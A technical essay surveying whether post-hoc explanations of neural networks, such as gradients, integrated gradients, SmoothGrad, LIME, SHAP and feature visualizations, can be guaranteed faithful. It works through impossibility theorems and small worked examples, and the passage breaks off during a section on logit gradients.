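# Can post-hoc explanations of neural networks trained by gradient descent be guaranteed faithful?

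## What a post-hoc explanation claims about a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, which a computer sets by fitting the function to examples. Such networks classify medical scans and write text, but no programmer wrote the rules they follow. Any such rules are spread across the weights, often billions of them, in a form people cannot read. A post-hoc explanation is an account of the network's behaviour that is computed after training, without changing the network, and is meant to be readable. The most familiar kind is a heat map over an image, whose bright pixels are supposed to mark what mattered for the classification.

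Such an account can look right but be wrong about the network. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, warn that false but convincing explanations lead to unsupported confidence in AI. People can deliberately build networks whose explanations are misleading. It is harder to know whether ordinary training can produce such networks unintentionally, and whether anything could guarantee that it does not. Any answer depends on what a reader must believe about the network to accept the explanation.

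### Networks and training

Write the network as f(x), where x = (x₁, …, x_d) holds the input features: pixels, say, or a patient's age and blood pressure. The network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the layer before it by weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, typically ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A classifier ends with one score per class, the logit z_c, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

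p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The training loss L(θ) measures how badly a network with weights θ fits the labels of the training examples. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly takes a small step, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η sets the step size. Apart from the occasional penalty on large weights, the loss depends only on the network's outputs for the training examples, so it has no term for the accuracy of a heat map.

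### The main explanations and what readers take from them

An attribution is an explanation that gives each input feature a score for its part in one prediction. The simplest is the input gradient, the vector of derivatives ∂f/∂x_i of one output with respect to each feature, with the weights fixed. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use a class's logit as that output. This choice affects the scores because, when a class's probability is close to 1, a small change in the input can change the logit a lot while barely changing the probability.

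*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) interprets the input gradient as the difference a tiny change in each pixel would make to the class score. Under that interpretation, the gradient is correct by definition wherever the derivative exists. But most people who look at a heat map also conclude that the bright pixels produced the classification and the dark ones did not. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a counterexample to that conclusion, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1 but stops rising at x = 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero. A tiny change to x makes no difference there, but it would be absurd to conclude that x had nothing to do with the output.

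Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′, such as a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line between them:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, and in the example x gets the full 1. The reader's claim is now that the scores divide up the difference between this prediction and the one at the baseline, so the claim depends on which baseline is used. With a black baseline, black pixels always score zero, so the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball.

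SmoothGrad averages input gradients over n noisy copies of the input:

SG(x) = (1/n) Σ_k ∇f(x + ε_k), with each ε_k drawn from a Gaussian of standard deviation σ

With many samples, the SmoothGrad map converges to the gradient of a blurred version of f, so it describes average sensitivity in a neighbourhood whose width σ the user sets. Smilkov and colleagues got their best-looking maps with noise at 10–20% of the pixel range. That neighbourhood is fairly wide, so a reader who takes the map to describe only the clean image is overinterpreting it.

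LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), makes many variants of the input, runs the network on them and fits a simple model, usually linear, to the results. The claim is that the network behaves like this simple model near the original input. The definition of "near" and the kind of variants used are again settings.

SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a joint gain among the players. Imagine revealing the features one at a time and noting how much the output changes when feature j appears. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all orders of revealing:

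φ_j = Σ_S (|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!) · (v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S))

Here S runs over the sets of features that do not contain j, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are known. A network needs a value for every input, so the unknown features have to be filled in. The marginal version fills them with values from the data regardless of the known features, while the conditional version uses values that fit the known features. Lundberg and Lee, who proposed SHAP, wanted the conditional version but settled for the marginal one because it takes less computation, as Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) recount in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two versions agree only when the features are independent of one another, which is rare in real data.

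These attributions measure different quantities. Sundararajan and colleagues consider f = min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients attributes the whole change of 1 to x₁ and nothing to x₂, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the line from baseline to input. The Shapley value gives each feature one half. Both answers are exact and complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either "somewhat subjective". *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows more generally that eight popular methods, including all the attributions above, fit a linear approximation to the network and differ only in the neighbourhood and the measure of error. An attribution without its neighbourhood or baseline is therefore an incomplete claim, and whether it is faithful has no definite answer.

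Feature visualizations and circuits explain a network's internal parts. A feature visualization is an input synthesised to activate a chosen unit as strongly as possible, x* = argmax_x a(x), where a(x) is the unit's activation. If the search succeeds, it shows that this one artificial input strongly activates the unit. Readers usually conclude that the unit detects the same sort of thing in ordinary images, but the optimization doesn't test this. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts claimed to carry out a given behaviour, such as a group of neurons that copies text in a language model. Readers conclude that these parts produce the behaviour and that the rest of the network could change without affecting it.

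A circuit can reproduce a network's outputs and still misdescribe how the network computes them, an error that most of the attributions above avoid. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that SmoothGrad and SHAP depend only on the function from input to output, so two networks with different weights but identical outputs everywhere get identical scores. Those two networks may contain different circuits, and comparing their outputs can't show which network contains which circuit.

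### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation's claim is true of the network on a stated set of inputs. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers often conflate the two. They describe a case where this confusion would do harm, in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model made that prediction.

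An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People would trust the sensible-looking highlights, distrust the silly ones and make better decisions as a result, yet every highlight would misrepresent the model's reasoning. They conclude that humans cannot judge faithfulness, since anyone who understood the model would not need the explanation. This is true of a large network trained on real data, but it goes a little too far for cases like the small examples here, where the function is known exactly and a person can check the explanation by hand.

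The SmoothGrad paper shows how easily plausibility can replace faithfulness as the standard for judging explanations. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that the speckles in raw gradient maps might faithfully reflect what the network does. Without ground truth, they compare methods by whether the highlights fall on the object rather than the background. If a network recognised boats by the water around them, this test would favour an unfaithful map that highlighted the boat over a faithful one that highlighted the water.

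Faithfulness is defined as a matter of degree because strict faithfulness is unrealistic. An explanation is shorter than the network and loses information, so the two will differ on some input. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore urge researchers to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or region of inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring this degree as an open problem, because every available measure is a proxy with its own assumptions.

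### A faithful explanation that misleads

A claim can be true of the network and false of the world. The standard example comes from brain imaging. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, imagine one sensor that records a brain signal mixed with a strong disturbance such as the heartbeat, and another that records the disturbance alone. Let s be the signal, either +1 or −1, which is also the label, and let n be the disturbance, independent of s. The inputs are

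x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n

and the best rule is f(x) = x₁ − x₂, which returns s and never errs. Suppose that n is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. A classifier that goes by the sign of x₁ alone is then wrong about 37% of the time, and one that has only x₂ can do no better than a coin toss. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable: it improves the prediction without carrying any information about the label.

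The input gradient of f is (1, −1) everywhere. It is perfectly faithful to the function, since raising x₂ by one while holding x₁ fixed lowers the output by exactly one. Concluding from it that x₂ predicts the label would be a mistake, and one that could do serious harm. The neuroimaging paper gives the example of a surgeon who uses a classifier's weights to decide where to cut. Trusting only the large weights doesn't help either. In another example from the same paper, the optimal classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one, although their correlations with the label are 0.04 and 0.83.

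Wilming and colleagues work out what a range of methods return on a Gaussian version of this problem, and most give the suppressor a non-zero score. The scores for the input (4, 3), where s = 1 and n = 3, are as follows.

| Explanation | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient and SmoothGrad | 1 | −1 |
| LIME with Gaussian sampling (up to scale) | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 4 | −3 |
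| SHAP, marginal version | 4 | −3 |
| SHAP, conditional version | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Covariance of each input with the output | 1 | 0 |

The two versions of SHAP give x₂ opposite signs, though both are calculated correctly. The marginal version compares x₂ = 3 with its average of 0, and since f subtracts x₂, it attributes −3 to x₂. The conditional version measures how learning x₂ changes the output an observer expects. If the observer already knows x₁ = 4, the expected output rises from about 0.42 to 1, a gain of 0.58. If the observer learns x₂ first, the expected output does not change. The conditional version averages the two orders and attributes 0.29 to x₂.

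The last row is a correction that the neuroimaging paper proposes. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies it to brain scans because it correctly shows that the signal is in x₁ and not in x₂. But it would be an unfaithful account of the function, because it suggests that the output ignores x₂. No single pair of numbers can both locate the signal and describe the function. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes importance for the model's decision from importance as a statistical relation to the target.

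The set of inputs matters here too. Realistic inputs lie in a region called the data manifold, which in this example consists of two parallel lines, x₁ − x₂ = 1 and x₁ − x₂ = −1. Changing x₂ alone can produce an input on neither line, such as (4, 4), which can never occur. A stronger heartbeat in the actual patient would raise both sensor readings together and leave the output unchanged. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, make this observation about a nearly identical example and doubt whether it means much to say that a model "uses a feature". But the phrase has two clear senses. It can mean that the function depends on x₂, which is true here, or that the output varies with the heartbeat, which is false.

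They also give a medical example. Suppose a disease is associated with high blood pressure but not with age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model will subtract the part of blood pressure that age accounts for, so an attribution will highlight age, and a doctor may mistake age for a risk factor. Haufe and colleagues conclude that faithfulness to the model is not enough for most of what people want from explanations, such as scientific discovery or choosing a treatment. They are right about those purposes, which also require knowledge of how the data arose that analyzing the network alone can't supply. Whether the explanation is true of the network is a separate question, and someone who wants to know how a model will respond to an altered input needs the answer.

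### Three things a guarantee could cover

People who ask for guaranteed faithfulness may mean any of three things, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

A guarantee for a function class covers every function the network might be, given what is known about it. For example, if f is linear, the input gradient gives the exact effect of changing any feature by any amount, regardless of how f was trained. Some narrow claims hold for much larger classes. For any network built from the usual units, the scores of integrated gradients sum to f(x) − f(x′). The broader claims that readers take from a heat map have no such guarantee, and Han and colleagues prove that no linear approximation to a non-linear network is accurate in every neighbourhood.

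A guarantee for training covers whatever network gradient descent reaches, perhaps with high probability over the random initial weights and the choice of examples. Misleading functions may exist in the class so long as training stays away from them. The sensor example permits a guarantee of this kind. For a linear rule w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with squared error, the expected loss is

(w₁ − 1)² + σ²(w₁ + w₂)²

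where σ is now the standard deviation of n. Its only minimum is at (1, −1), and gradient descent with a small enough step gets there from any starting point, so one can predict the explanation before training begins. With deep networks many different settings of the weights fit the same examples, and everything then depends on implicit bias, the tendency of gradient descent to reach some of the solutions that fit the data rather than others.

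A certificate is a check that, if it succeeds, proves a stated property of a single trained network, either with certainty or with a stated probability. Its validity doesn't depend on how the weights were obtained. A successful check on one network doesn't show that the property holds for another network trained the same way from a different random initialization.

Most users probably assume, without proof, that normal training produces networks that are well behaved enough for post-hoc explanations to be faithful. Someone who runs SHAP on a new classifier has proved nothing about that particular network, and is unlikely to believe that the scores are informative for every possible function. The methods don't ensure that the assumption holds. Madsen and colleagues write that designers develop them independently of how the model was trained, usually with only a simple requirement such as differentiability,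 and have no control over the model. In 2017, Smilkov and colleagues wrote that they saw no reason to expect typical training to produce smoothly varying derivatives. They moved gradually from one photograph to another that no human could tell apart from it. The network's classification stayed correct throughout, but the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated strongly.

An accidental failure is a misleading explanation of a network whose training contained nothing aimed at the explanation. A network deliberately built to have misleading explanations proves that its function class contains such functions, which is enough to refute a guarantee for the class. It does not show how common accidental failures are, because its designer used an objective that ordinary training lacks. Gradient descent on a plain loss might produce such functions constantly or practically never. Trusting the developer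 does not settle the matter either, because even if an honest developer adds nothing to the loss to make explanations misleading, the usual loss has no term that keeps them accurate.

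## Impossibility theorems for whole classes of functions

With a guarantee for a whole function class, nobody would have to study a network's training or test its weights. Several groups have proved that no such guarantee exists for the conclusions people usually draw from popular explanations. Most of the proofs work by finding two functions in the class that get the same explanation but differ in a property the reader cares about. Someone who sees only the explanation can't tell which function it came from, so any definite conclusion about that property will be wrong for one of them.

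### Attributions that add up to the change in output

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies questions about how a model's output changes when one feature x_j moves by at most δ and the others stay fixed. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would raise their score. The paper proves that two properties, usually advertised as strengths of an attribution method, make it unreliable for answering such questions.

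Completeness takes a slightly more general form here, with the average output over a baseline distribution μ in place of the output at a single baseline:

Σ_j φ_j = f(x) − E[f(X)], with X drawn from μ

For integrated gradients, μ is usually a single input, and for SHAP it is the training data. Linearity means that when a function has no interactions, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), each feature gets the score it would get if its own term were the whole function. Integrated gradients and the usual, marginal version of SHAP have both properties.

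A network with one input is enough to show the problem. Take the input x = 1 and the baseline 0, and compare

f_a(x) = x

f_b(x) = (11/9) · ReLU(x) − (20/9) · ReLU(x − 0.9)

The function f_b rises from 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9 and then falls, passing through 1 at x = 1. With a single feature, completeness alone determines the attribution, so integrated gradients gives both functions the same attribution, f_a(1) − f_a(0) = f_b(1) − f_b(0) = 1. But at x = 1 the slope of f_a is +1 and the slope of f_b is −1. If x is income and the output is a credit score, a small increase in income raises the applicant's score under f_a and lowers it under f_b.

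Functions that call for the same advice can also give a feature different scores. Suppose f_c equals x above x = 0.9 but rises in a straight line from −4 at x = 0 to 0.9 at x = 0.9. It is identical to f_a near the applicant, yet the score under f_c is 5. A score of zero also doesn't show that the feature has no effect near the input. If a function rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.5, then falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, the feature's score at x = 1 is zero even though the slope there is −2. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values close to zero as meaning that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival.

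The general theorem covers any number of inputs and any pair of behaviours near x. It assumes that the baseline puts some weight on values of x_j outside the interval from x_j − δ to x_j + δ, as a black image nearly always does. It also assumes that, for any behaviour near x the user asks about, the function class includes the functions that behave that way inside the interval and consist of two linear pieces outside it. Sufficiently large ReLU networks meet this condition for any piecewise linear behaviour, because they can represent every continuous piecewise linear function exactly.

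The proof uses functions that depend on x_j alone. Linearity then reduces the problem to one dimension, where completeness forces the score of x_j to be f(x) − E[f(X)]. The behaviour near x fixes f(x), but the values of f further away can be chosen to make the average E[f(X)] any number. So for every behaviour near x and every number φ, some function in the class has that behaviour and gives x_j the score φ.

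Bilodeau and colleagues express the consequence as a statistical test. Suppose the user looks at the attribution and decides, perhaps with the help of a coin, whether the output rises or falls with x_j. Let specificity be the chance of a correct answer for the worst rising function, and sensitivity the chance for the worst falling one. A rising and a falling function can have the same attribution, so the user answers "falling" with the same probability h for both. The answer is right with probability h for the falling function and 1 − h for the rising one, and therefore

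sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss that ignores the network altogether achieves a sum of exactly 1.

That theorem covers the worst case, but the problem can also be common on average, even in a class too simple for the theorem to apply. One example is the class of functions f(x) = ax² − x at the input x = 1, where a is drawn from a standard Gaussian and the baseline is 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability. The score, 0.36a − 1, is positive only if a exceeds 2.78, but the slope, 2a − 1, is positive whenever a exceeds 0.5. About 31% of the time, a falls between those two values, and a user who infers the sign of the slope from the sign of the score gets it wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this error rate is between 25% and 50% for functions of the form axⁿ − x, for every n of at least 2, if the baseline X has mean zero and E[Xⁿ] is between 1/2 and 1.

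The plain input gradient does better on this question, since it correctly returns +1 for f_a and −1 for f_b. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove a proposition that, for small enough changes, the gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. But how small the change must be depends on the function. Their proposition uses one interval for the entire class, which is too strong if the class includes functions that are flat at x and turn steep immediately afterwards, because their gradient at x is zero, just as it is for a constant.

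The theorem by Han and colleagues about linear approximations also gives a lower bound on how wrong a local explanation must be elsewhere. Let G be the set of simple functions that an explanation may use, usually linear ones, and let d(f, G) be the largest error that the best function in G makes over all inputs. An explanation can be very accurate near x, but because it belongs to G, its error is at least d(f, G) at some input. Its largest error over any neighbourhood containing that input is therefore also at least d(f, G). For f(x) = |x| between −1 and 1, the best line is the constant 1/2, whose largest error is 1/2. The gradient at x = 0.5 gives the line g(x) = x, which is exact for positive inputs but off by 2 at x = −1.

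Han and colleagues call this a no-free-lunch theorem. Its practical importance is modest because the neighbourhood where the explanation is inaccurate may extend far beyond anything the user asked about, and because d(f, G) is zero when f is simple enough to belong to G. The result on complete and linear methods is harder to escape because the wrong conclusion concerns the interval the user chose.

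### What a unit's maximum and minimum reveal

The same approach works for feature visualizations. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) treat a unit as a function f from images to activations, with pixels and activations scaled between 0 and 1. They assume an ideal search that finds the input x_max with the strongest activation and the input x_min with the weakest, along with their activations, f_max and f_min. The user then tries to predict f(x) for other inputs, using any rule.

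Guessing the midpoint (f_max + f_min)/2 everywhere is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that for most function classes no rule can guarantee anything better. Suppose a unit with one input has its minimum of 0 at x = 0 and its maximum of 1 at x = 1, and consider

f₁(x) = max(0, 2x − 1) and f₂(x) = min(1, 2x)

The function f₁ stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises to 1, while f₂ reaches 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. Both fit the visualization, but at x = 0.5 their outputs are 0 and 1. Any prediction for that input is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them, and the user can't tell whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Because f₂ reaches its maximum at many inputs, a search might return a different one, but tilting the flat stretches very slightly prevents this and barely changes the outputs.

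Neither function decreases, and both consist of straight pieces, so knowing that a unit is monotonic or piecewise affine doesn't help. With two inputs, even knowing that the unit is affine, meaning linear plus a constant, doesn't help. The functions x₁ and 1 − x₂ both have a minimum at (0, 1) and a maximum at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first is 1 and the second is 0.

These are the answers for the ten classes that Geirhos and colleagues list:

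| What the user knows about f | Can the user predict f(x), at least approximately? | Can the user tell whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network trained by empirical risk minimisation | No | No |
| Its steepness is at most L, with L known | No | Only for small L |
| It is piecewise affine | No | No |
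| It is monotonic | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| It is affine, with more than one input | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

A "no" means that, apart from some special cases, mostly affine functions, every function in the class has a counterpart with the same visualization whose outputs the user's rule predicts badly. Geirhos and colleagues prove that this error is at least a quarter of the range for convex functions and at least half for monotonic functions and for networks.

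The row on empirical risk minimisation covers a much broader class of networks than its name suggests. The term normally means choosing the function with the lowest average loss on the training examples, which is roughly what gradient descent attempts, so the row looks like a result about trained networks. But under the appendix's definition, a network f belongs to the class if there is some probability distribution over inputs and labels for which f has the lowest expected loss of all functions. The loss has to come from a family that includes squared error, for which the best output at each x is the average label there.

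With that definition, every network f with outputs between 0 and 1 belongs to the class. If inputs are drawn uniformly and each input x has the label 1 with probability f(x) and 0 otherwise, the average label at x is f(x), so f is the best function for that distribution. The row for this class therefore adds nothing to the row for neural networks in general.

The proof for this row uses the same device, with a separate distribution of labels for each of f₁ and f₂. Near x = 0.5, the labels are almost all 0 for f₁ and almost all 1 for f₂, so a developer with either set of training data could tell the two functions apart by looking at it. The definition doesn't account for the fact that real training uses one finite data set, or that gradient descent takes a particular route from random starting weights. Hidden units don't even have labels of their own to fit. The class is therefore not the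 set of networks that gradient descent reaches, and the theorem doesn't show how often that set contains pairs like f₁ and f₂.

Geirhos and colleagues also built networks with misleading feature visualizations and almost unchanged accuracy, so some good image classifiers do have misleading visualizations. Their experiments on a standard network, which are separate from the theorems, suggest that it processes visualizations differently from natural images.

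### Explanations that leave the function as uncertain as before

Each of these theorems concerns a particular question, such as whether the output rises with a feature. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proposes a criterion that doesn't depend on the question, namely how much an explanation narrows down the possible functions.

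Suppose the user knows that f belongs to a class F and has seen the prediction f(x₀). The functions in F that make the same prediction at x₀ form a set, F_predict. Once the user also sees the explanation, only the functions that share both the prediction and the explanation remain possible, and these form a smaller set, F_explain. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if F_explain has a lower Rademacher complexity than F_predict. For a set of functions H, this complexity is

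R_n(H) = E[ max over f in H of (1/n) Σ_i σ_i f(x_i) ]

To compute it, we draw n random inputs x_i and toss a coin for each to get a label σ_i of +1 or −1. We then find the function in H that agrees best with these random labels, and average the agreement over many draws. If a set of functions can match any labels, we learn very little about what f does at other inputs from knowing that f belongs to it.

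For linear functions, the prediction and the gradient together determine f completely, so F_explain contains a single function and has complexity zero. Decision trees, however, divide the input space into boxes and give one constant output per box, so their gradient is zero almost everywhere. Learning that it is zero at x₀ excludes the trees that have an edge exactly there, but the remaining trees are just as flexible, so Günther and colleagues don't count the gradient as informative. They also don't count an "explanation" that merely repeats f(x₀) as informative, because it excludes nothing, even though it is perfectly faithful.

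For the class of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1, the gradient is uninformative for every function, every number n of sampled inputs, and every input x₀ not on the edge of the input space. The proof takes the function that best matches the random labels and changes it only in a tiny region around x₀, so that it has the required gradient there. The region can be small enough to contain none of the n sampled inputs, so the changed function matches the labels just as well. The same argument works for functions that stay within a small distance ε of a linear one, because a tiny ripple at x₀ can produce any gradient. Limiting the steepness of the functions doesn't help unless one also limits how quickly the gradient changes.

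SHAP uses values of f far from x₀, but its marginal version depends only on the average of f and on its values at inputs that share at least one feature value with x₀. A decision tree of unlimited depth can match all the random labels inside boxes small enough to avoid those inputs, and still have any average. Günther and colleagues conclude that SHAP is uninformative for such trees. They prove the same for sums of one-feature trees, although SHAP gives the exact contribution of every term in such a sum.

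They also construct an example in which the failure comes from the data manifold. All the data lie on the diagonal x₁ = x₂ of a square, and each function f is constant on the cells of a grid and averages zero over the data. Marginal SHAP also evaluates f off the diagonal, where there are no data. Changing f there can change the scores without changing any prediction on the diagonal, so the scores are uninformative about f on realistic inputs.

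Günther and colleagues also examine explanations that don't score features. An anchor is a rule such as "income above 40,000 and age between 30 and 50", together with its precision, the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same label as x₀. Anchors with precision below 100% are uninformative for trees of unlimited depth. A counterfactual explanation is an input that gets a different label from x₀. Counterfactuals are uninformative for both those trees and the continuous functions, because these classes are flexible enough to fit one more label along with all the others. These negative results don't apply to anchors with 100% precision or to counterfactuals that are certain to be the nearest ones, but practical software doesn't guarantee that the counterfactuals it finds are the nearest.

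The result on anchors shows how demanding the criterion is. If a rule has a precision of 99%, a user who draws a random input satisfying it can predict the label and be right 99% of the time, whichever class f belongs to. Most people would call that useful. The rule counts as uninformative only because, for any n sampled inputs, some tree in the class could have its exceptions to the rule at exactly those inputs. So Günther and colleagues go too far when they write that one can't deduce "any tangible information" from current explanations unless the developer vouches for the function's simplicity or the explanation's stability.

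Their propositions also don't cover the neural networks people use in practice. The results on SHAP and anchors are about decision trees. The results on gradients are mostly about very large classes, such as all differentiable functions, and a network of fixed size is far less flexible. Similar results could plausibly hold for very large networks, but that would need a separate proof.

### Rankings of correlated features

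People often use attributions to rank features by importance. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint by three independent researchers, proves that no such ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if equally good models differ in which of two correlated features they rely on more. A ranking is faithful if it places one feature above another whenever the model relies on it more, and stable if retraining the model doesn't change it. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that scores add up.

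Suppose that two sensors always give the same reading, so that x₁ = x₂ in all realistic data, and consider

f(x) = 0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂ and f′(x) = 0.4x₁ + 0.6x₂

f and f′ give identical outputs on every realistic input, so no test on such data can distinguish them. A faithful ranking puts x₁ first for f and x₂ first for f′, so any single ranking used for both must be wrong for one of them or place x₁ and x₂ in a tie. The preprint's proof is only slightly longer than this argument.

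The result depends mainly on the assumption, which Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property. It requires that, for every pair of features in a correlated group, some models in the class rank the features one way and some the other. This is certainly true if the two features are interchangeable in the data, because swapping those two inputs to a model gives an equally accurate model with the opposite ranking. Correlation alone doesn't guarantee it. If x₁ and x₂ measure the same quantity but x₂ is much noisier, all the accurate models may rely more on x₁.

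Caraker and colleagues also argue that if a random training procedure treats two features alike, each will rank first half the time. They concede that one step, the claim that exact ties never occur, is informal. For neural networks, they claim a result only under the assumption that training makes one feature in each correlated group dominant. A computer has checked the core proof, but that check can't show whether the assumption holds for a given model. The preprint's account of earlier work also needs some caution. It credits Bilodeau and colleagues with proving that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but integrated gradients has both.

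The rankings for f and f′ can each be exactly right about their own network without contradicting the theorem. Someone who wants to know about only one network can therefore give up stability without losing anything they need. But it would be a mistake to train one network, rank its features and report the result as what matters in the data. Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets, for models that combine many small decision trees.

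### From the class to the trained network

The theorems don't show that these methods fail on trained networks, since gradient descent might avoid the functions that cause the failures. Whether f_b from the credit example is a realistic danger depends on the training data. If the examples follow y = x at many points between 0 and 1, f_a fits them perfectly and f_b is too high by 0.2 at x = 0.9, so training will favour f_a. If the only examples are at x = 0 and x = 1, both functions fit perfectly, and which one training produces depends on something other than the loss. The theorems on function classes don't distinguish between these two cases because they don't take the training data into account.

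The researchers mostly acknowledge this. Bilodeau and colleagues write that their theory doesn't rule out help from structure in the data or the learning algorithm, and Günther and colleagues take f as given without considering how it was learned. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are at least simple and numerous, so nobody can dismiss them as contrived functions that gradient descent would never learn. This is a fair point, and it also applies to f_b, which needs only two ReLU units. But a simple function can still be an unlikely result of training. Geirhos and colleagues say that finding out how likely their counterexamples are would require solving some very large open problems in learning theory.

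Some evidence also favours the explanations. Geirhos and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people used visualizations to guess which of two natural images strongly activated a unit, and did better than chance. The task was easier than the one in the theorems, because one image had an extremely high activation and the other an extremely low one. Still, the theorems allow any amount of success on particular units, and imply only that the same way of guessing would fail for other functions in the class. Geirhos and colleagues object that an observer can't know in advance whether it will work for a given unit. That objection rules out a guarantee, but it is much weaker against everyday use, since success on many units of ordinary networks is some reason to expect success on the next one.

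To test attributions on trained networks, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks from different random seeds on each of eight standard data sets, five of tabular data and three of small images. Nothing in the training concerned explanations. For each network, they took 20 test inputs and moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They recorded whether the output was higher on average when the feature increased than when it decreased, and whether the output varied unusually strongly. Then they tried to predict both results from the attributions.

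Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better on tabular data, but on images all the methods were close to random. The image results deserve less weight because each feature was a single pixel. A small change to one pixel probably has very little effect on the output, and the SHAP software scored images by blocking out whole groups of pixels. The tabular results are stronger evidence that, in ordinary networks, people can't safely infer from a feature's high score that raising the feature will raise the output. They don't show that the scores were miscalculated or failed to sum correctly.

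Users with that question can skip the attribution and run the network on many inputs near x. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works if there is a known limit on how steep the function is. In their example, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect more than 90% of the cases in which a 5% change to a group of ten features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together.

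Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin advertised LIME as a faithful way to explain the predictions of any classifier. Given the theorems, anyone who guarantees faithfulness has to state what the reader can conclude from the explanation, and then name a fact about the data, the training or the individual network that rules out the functions for which that conclusion is false. It isn't enough that f is a ReLU network, or that it minimises the expected loss for some data distribution, because f₁ and f₂ satisfy both conditions.

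## What the training loss leaves undetermined in an explanation

When several functions fit the training data equally well, as f_a and f_b can, it's usually very hard to work out which one gradient descent will reach. But the calculation is short in two cases that matter for explanations. In one, all the logits share a term that doesn't affect the probabilities. In the other, the data never vary in some direction of input space. In both cases, plain gradient descent leaves part of the random initial weights unchanged, and that part can show up in the explanation.

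### A term shared by all the logits

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged for every input, because the factor exp(g(x)) cancels in the softmax. But the gradient of each logit changes by ∇g(x). Since g can be any function, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) conclude in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that logit gradients can be arbitrary without any change to the classifier.

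Take a classifier with two inputs and the logits

z₁ = x₁ + 5x₂ and z₂ = −x₁ + 5x₂

The term 5x₂ cancels, so the probability of class 1 is 1/(1 + exp(−2x₁)), which doesn't depend on x₂. But the gradient of z₁ is (1, 5), so someone who explains the first logit will think x₂ matters five times as much as x₁. The difference z₁ − z₂ = 2x₁ has the gradient (2, 0), which correctly shows that only x₁ matters. Integrated gradients have the same problem when applied to z₁. At the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), they give x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 5. These scores are faithful to the logit and sum to the change in it, but most of that change doesn't affect the classification.

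One way to remove g is to explain the probability, whose gradient contains only differences between logit gradients:

∇p_c = p_c Σ_k p_k (∇z_c − ∇z_k)

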